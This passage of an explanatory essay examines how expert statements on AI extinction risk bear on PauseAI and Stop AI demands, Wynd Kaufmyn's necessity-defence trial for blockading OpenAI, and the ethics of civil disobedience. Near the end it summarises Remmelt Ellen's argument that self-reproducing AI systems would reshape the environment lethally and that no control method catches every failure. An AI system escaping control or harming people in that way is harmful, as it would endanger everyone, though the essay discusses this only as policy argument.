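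The second letter's demand is narrower than either protest group's. PauseAI would halt the most advanced systems now in development, whereas someone could sign the letter and be happy for companies to keep training models that fall short of superintelligence. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, but the letter sets out conditions for ending one. Russell, who signed it, commented that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Stop AI might reply that nobody will ever meet the letter's conditions, but the signatories didn't predict that.

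In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a third text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that the world "may need the option to buy time". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of that work. It did not say when those tools should be used, so a campaigner would be wrong to describe the signatories as calling for a pause.

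### Where five experts stand

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Position on stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Prohibit superintelligence until the statement's conditions are met |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | The same, and a six-month pause in 2023 |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | The same as Bengio, with rules that developers can't yet meet |
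| Hassabis | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | A pause if the whole world agrees (January 2026) |
| Amodei | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Slow down, but don't pause (November 2026) |

Hinton told CNN in May 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because China would carry on if Americans stopped. He later signed the 2025 statement, which is consistent with that reasoning because the statement isn't limited to American companies. But a protester seeking expert support for halting today's training runs will do better to cite Bengio or Russell.

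Russell's position is probably the closest to PauseAI's. In a September 2025 remark that ControlAI quotes, he said that regulation must reduce the risk "to an acceptable level", and that developers can't comply with any effective rule because they don't understand what they are building. If governments passed such a rule, development would have to stop until a developer could comply, which would effectively be a pause.

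PauseAI's release also states that Hassabis "would support a pause in principle". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said, adding that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards. PauseAI's sentence is accurate because "in principle" signals that he had conditions, though it doesn't say what they were. The omission does little harm, since PauseAI itself wants a global pause. A sceptic could accept this version: "Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to it."

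*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected the others to agree soon. Hassabis had also argued that a pause could backfire. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, he said, a lone programmer might afterwards have enough computing power at home to build what only a large company can build today. This argument applies to a pause that limits training but not chip development.

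Hassabis has since proposed something more specific. His July 2026 plan is for an American-led standards body, funded by the AI companies, that would check the most capable models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous, but he has left open when it should do so.

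### Amodei's six weeks

Amodei is the clearest example of an expert who fears a catastrophe but rejects a pause. In 2025, he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed the third.

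He does want to slow down. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But he added that setting a slower pace "does not mean halting model training".

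On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A post on the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), quotes the passage in full, but its title uses "paused" where Amodei wrote "delayed". The title is defensible for that one stage of training, but a campaigner who shortened it to "Anthropic has paused" would attribute to Amodei a policy he rejects in the same essay.

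Protesters can still use Anthropic's six-week delay against part of Amodei's argument. Anthropic voluntarily stopped an important piece of work and stayed in business, so a short halt by one company is feasible. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could lose its position during a much longer halt, and the delay is little evidence of whether governments could enforce a worldwide one.

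Other critics think Amodei is offering far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop the car. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He mainly criticized Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. His comparison assumes that one developer can stop without the others. Amodei complained at Davos that an agreement for rivals to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

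Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to go first. If that is the main obstacle, governments have a reason to act, and protesters are right to march on Downing Street as well as OpenAI. This argument doesn't address Amodei's other objection, that a pause would be undesirable even if everyone agreed to it.

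### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Protesters have a good reply to all these disagreements. Experts can inform the public about how large a risk is, but how much risk to accept is a political choice, on which a computer scientist has no more authority than a nurse or a bus driver. A surgeon can tell a patient that one in twenty people die during an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The risk from AI would fall on everyone, so everyone should have a say. On this view, it doesn't matter that Amodei considers a pause undesirable or that 39% of researchers wanted faster progress, because those are preferences about other people's lives as well as their own.

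The reply is strongest against the present arrangement, in which a few companies choose the level of risk for everybody. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. He thinks the public should take Amodei's writing only seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Protesters can make that argument without proving whether the risk is 5% or 25%, as long as they show it is serious enough for the public to deserve a vote.

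But the reply also limits what activists can prove by citing experts. If Amodei has no special authority on whether a pause is desirable, neither do Hinton and Bengio on whether a prohibition is. Their signatures on the 2025 statement carry expert weight for the factual part of the case, that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. On whether the danger justifies a ban, their views and Russell's carry no more weight than anyone else's. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year is a judgement of the same kind. He may be right about what humanity would accept, but his expertise in AI gives him no special knowledge of it.

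The drawbacks of a pause raise the same problem. Dan Hendrycks, who had kept remedies out of the extinction statement, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for specialised systems such as those that predict protein structures. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules but changed his mind because companies had blocked them for years. His reason is political, so his knowledge of neural networks doesn't make it more convincing. On the same panel, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Engineers can estimate how much monitoring a ban would take, but it is for citizens to decide whether that would be too much.

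Public opinion may be on the protesters' side. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% agreed with the institute's demand and only 5% supported the status quo. If the choice is political, this polling is more relevant than any survey of researchers. However, it comes from the organisation behind the demand, and it is easier to agree with a statement than to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

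Facts and choices are also harder to separate than the reply suggests. The 2025 statement seems to leave safety to scientists and consent to the public, but scientists could all agree that a superintelligence had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether that was safe. Someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and by the protesters' own argument that should be the public.

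The public also needs an estimate of the risk to choose. A voter who would accept a 1% chance of extinction this century might let AI companies carry on if she believed the superforecasters' 0.38%, but stop them if she believed the AI experts' 3%. A voter who shared Russell's limit would stop them either way. The more risk people are willing to accept, the more the decision depends on which experts are right, which protesters have the most trouble showing.

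## Can expert opinion justify breaking the law over AI?

Expert opinion can show that a lawbreaker's fear of AI is reasonable, but not that she needed to break the law. Whether she needed to depends on how soon the danger will arrive, whether lawful protest could work and whether the offence would help. Stop AI planned to defend its blockades of OpenAI by arguing that they were necessary to prevent extinction. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at the 2026 trial of one of its members, Wynd Kaufmyn, but the jury convicted her.

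### From the first blockades to a jail sentence

Members of Stop AI blocked the road outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another of its offices on 24 September and 21 October. Stop AI announced on an events page that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would go on trial for this in January 2025. They planned to plead necessity, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, hoped that winning would leave members free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors. An acquittal would not have done that, because a trial verdict doesn't bind other courts, the police could still have removed the protesters, and OpenAI could have sued them.

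The two men were still awaiting trial at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, on Saturday 22 February, they went back to OpenAI with Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. The offices were closed. Reichstadter chained the front doors shut, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

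The three admitted what they had done and said they wanted a trial to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Kaufmyn's lawyer wanted Altman's testimony to support the necessity defence. At a press conference before a hearing, Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us" as one of her reasons for the blockade. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge quashed the subpoena in December and that Kaufmyn said she hoped to reissue it.

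Kirchner missed a court hearing that November and then disappeared. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December for returning to OpenAI's offices, apparently in breach of a court order. Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

On 9 June 2026 the district attorney announced that a jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge then dismissed a business interference charge on First Amendment free speech grounds. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counted as two. It also ordered her to pay fines, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according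 to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

### Russell in two courtrooms

Kaufmyn told reporters that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had" from Russell. Ynet reported that her fear did not persuade the jurors, which suggests that they considered the necessity defence. But a guilty verdict comes without reasons, so it can't show whether they doubted the danger, doubted that the blockade would reduce it, or were allowed to consider the defence at all.

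A few weeks earlier, Russell had been an expert witness in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would not let him discuss extinction. Musk's lawyer objected that this kept scientifically accepted risks from the jury. She answered that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Russell did testify that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage over the others, SecurityWeek reported.

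Musk accused his former partners of turning a non-profit into a business for their own gain, and a jury can decide that without knowing whether AI will kill everyone. The ruling in his case is therefore not a legal finding that AI can't cause extinction. A defendant who pleads necessity, however, has to talk about the danger, because it is her reason for acting.

### What California requires

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM 3403, lists six things a defendant must prove. The defendant has to show that each is more likely than not true, a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

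| What the defendant must prove | What expert statements can add |
| --- | --- |
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else | Strong evidence that people who know AI fear enormous harm, but little evidence of an emergency on the day |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Almost nothing |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Some help, though few people would think a chained door worse than extinction |
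| She actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | An explanation of where her fear came from |
| A reasonable person would also have believed the act was necessary | Good support for the fear, but not for the choice of act |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Nothing, and a protester who doesn't build AI hardly needs help here |

The defendant doesn't have to prove that extinction is more likely than not. If a house had a 10% chance of exploding this afternoon, most people would call that an emergency and forgive a neighbour who broke in to turn off the gas. The timing matters more than the percentage, because if the same 10% were spread over the next thirty years, the neighbour would have time to telephone the owner instead.

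Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". KQED noted that Stop AI often cites Geoffrey Hinton's 20% chance that AI could "wipe us out". Twenty percent is the top of his usual range, which NDTV reported as covering 30 years. The 2023 extinction statement has no date. More urgent warnings came too late to explain what Kaufmyn believed when she sat down at OpenAI's door. Jacob Coxon, for example, claimed in September 2026 that AI company employees feared extinction by the end of the decade.

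Reichstadter has a better argument for urgency. He compares humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". If companies might pass a point of no return without noticing, waiting for a clear emergency could mean acting too late. This is a reasonable case for precaution, but in court, someone who says nobody knows how close the edge is will struggle to prove that it was probably close on 22 February 2025.

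Ellen had planned to avoid this difficulty by having the defendants testify about harm OpenAI was already doing, such as helping people make disinformation and deepfakes. Present harms are easier to call imminent, but they are far smaller than extinction, and relying on them would make the experts' warnings of extinction irrelevant.

Prosecutors could easily argue that the protesters had a legal alternative. Police had told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The defence could reply that a protest on the pavement would not have stopped OpenAI, and that lawful protest had already failed. Dario Amodei did not respond to Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in 2025, but the strike came months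 after the blockade, and one company's silence is weak evidence that appeals to voters, legislators and courts would all fail too.

By August 2026 the lawful efforts were much larger. Senator Bernie Sanders had urged three AI companies to pause, and more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow the most advanced work (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*). A court would have to judge Kaufmyn by the alternatives she had in early 2025, when these efforts were smaller. Someone who blocked a door now would find it harder to argue that nobody with influence was listening. Kaufmyn has begun to protest at City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

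The biggest problem for the claim that the blockade prevented harm is that the offices were closed that Saturday, so it can have kept few people from their work. Even on a weekday, chaining an office door would not have shut down the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, or affected its rivals. Stop AI claimed in its October 2024 announcement that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen, commenting on the announcement, thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

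### The moral argument, link by link

A protester who fails to meet the legal test may still have been morally right. The argument from expert warnings to a blockade needs five claims:

1. Experts see a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. A chance of that size warrants strong precautions.
3. The right precaution is to stop developing advanced AI.
4. Lawful means of stopping it are inadequate.
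5. This blockade makes stopping it more likely.

Surveys and signed statements firmly support only the first claim. The second is a political judgement about how much risk to accept, and the experts disagree about the third. The fourth and fifth are about politics, such as whether blocking a doorway wins over legislators or annoys them, and a historian of protest movements would know more about that than a computer scientist like Hinton.

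Activists often reply that even a 5% risk is enough when everyone's life is at stake. This is a strong argument for the second claim, because a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, and hardly anyone would call strong precautions against that excessive. A 5% risk can also justify breaking the law. Suppose a passer-by sees a baby in a hot, locked car and thinks it has a 5% chance of dying before the owner returns. She should smash the window. But she can see that this will get the baby out, and she has no time to look for the owner. A 5% risk is enough in her case because her versions of the fourth and fifth claims are so secure.

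High stakes make it more important to know whether a blockade over AI helps or backfires, but they don't show which it does. Activists may still use the size of the stakes to try to make up for weak later claims in their argument. They could say that a blockade that lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which is surely worth a few hours of inconvenience. That calculation is correct, but if the blockade made the public slightly less sympathetic and *raised* the chance by one in a billion, it would lead to eight more deaths on average.

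The same reasoning also sets no limit on what a protester may do. If a tiny reduction in risk can justify chaining a door, it can justify much worse, including violence, which Stop AI rejects. A group that rules out violence needs a reason other than expected deaths, and must then accept that expected deaths alone can't justify chaining the door either.

### Civil disobedience without necessity

Kaufmyn said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Raising the alarm is a more realistic aim for a protest outside a closed office than physically preventing a catastrophe. Reichstadter also judged the blockades by the publicity they had won. Someone who breaks the law openly to be heard can justify it without showing that her act will stop OpenAI, but she has to show that the public is neglecting something serious, that the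 act will draw attention to it, and that the disruption is proportionate.

Expert opinion is much more useful for this argument. The extinction statement and the AI Impacts survey had shown that many scientists took the danger seriously, and companies were still building more capable systems. A protester can cite this as grounds for public alarm without proving that extinction is near, but she can't use it to show that a blockade raised the alarm better than a march would have.

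In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Holdo (2026) uses Kaufmyn's case to argue that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, who thought civil disobedience could help keep a democracy alive, and on Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront things they would rather not know. His argument doesn't depend on any estimate of the probability of extinction, so someone who doubts such estimates could accept it.

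Holdo also writes that scholars of democracy have never significantly debated whether protest is indispensable. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that *unlawful* protest is indispensable, or that this blockade was justified. His argument also applies to causes that contradict each other. People who believed that slowing AI would delay cures for cancer could chain the doors of PauseAI's offices and say that they, too, were confronting the public with something it preferred to ignore. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge which group is right about the danger, and that judgment again depends on expert opinion.

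Other lawbreakers have relied less on experts. Khan reports that more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that housed an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested 13 of them. The students complained about jobs, water use, political influence and the power of big technology companies, but not about extinction.

### Have any experts endorsed the blockades?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, came closest to endorsing illegal protest. At Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing, he urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately and said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Direct action can be lawful, but he was speaking in support of a woman on trial for a blockade, so his listeners could reasonably think he approved of it. A Stop AI organiser described Evitable as loosely affiliated with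 the group, so he is more an ally than an independent authority.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, found the trial farcical. He complained that a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for non-violent protest while AI chief executives, who say their products may cause human extinction, were not. His complaint is about unequal treatment, so someone could agree with it and still think the blockade was a mistake.

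Russell's appearance for the defence is even less of an endorsement. An expert witness tells a jury what he knows about a subject, and a toxicologist who testifies that a factory's waste is poisonous has not approved of sabotaging the factory. A campaigner can fairly say that Russell testified at Kaufmyn's trial, but his testimony alone does not show that he thinks people should blockade OpenAI.

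### "Greater than 99%"

Stop AI's October 2024 announcement cited a "14-30% chance" from polls of experts, but it also put the probability that AGI will cause human extinction at more than 99%. It argued that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI would never want something that leads to extinction. This is a bad inference, because an outcome can be unlikely even if nobody can prove it will never happen, such as a restaurant poisoning a customer.

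Ellen admitted that the announcement had made "a reasoning leap" and tried to fill the gap. He argued that AI systems that maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually change their surroundings to suit machines, for instance by producing temperatures and chemicals that kill people. He also argued that no method of control could catch every failure, so one would eventually be fatal.

The length of that time matters. If the risk of extinction were a constant 5% per century, the cumulative risk would pass 99% only after about 9,000 years, so a figure above 99% doesn't necessarily mean there is an emergency. Ellen thought that predictions of AGI within a year made no sense. His argument also assumes that people never get better at controlling AI, which most researchers evidently doubt. When AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" without any time limit, the median answer was still 5%.

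One reader of Ellen's post warned that people would check what experts think, find that only a fringe believed the figure, and dismiss the group as cranks. The reader pointed out that climate protesters gain credibility from the scientific work behind them. Another reader doubted that many people check, since climate groups have also made claims that go beyond the science and still done well. Ellen broadly agreed with the first reader.

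A group that believes extinction is nearly certain can honestly cite a much lower figure. People often argue from what their listeners already accept. A doctor who is sure an infection will kill a patient may tell him that even the most optimistic specialist puts the chance of death at one in twenty, and that this is reason enough to take the antibiotics. The argument is fair because the patient should take them at either figure, and because the doctor isn't hiding her own opinion.

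Stop AI's use of expert figures is harder to defend on both counts. The group wants a permanent ban, and a 5% or 19% risk doesn't obviously justify one. Someone who accepts those figures might prefer a pause until developers can show that their systems are safe. Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent because it believes nobody could ever show this, but the surveys don't support that belief.

Quoting the lower figure also misleads readers if they conclude that the experts share the group's belief. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 19% thinks there is an 81% chance that it won't happen. Someone who is more than 99% sure that it will happen would consider that researcher badly wrong, so it is odd for them to cite the researcher as an authority. Stop AI could avoid this by saying that its members think AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, that most AI researchers think it probably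 won't, and that the researchers' estimates are still high enough to be alarming.
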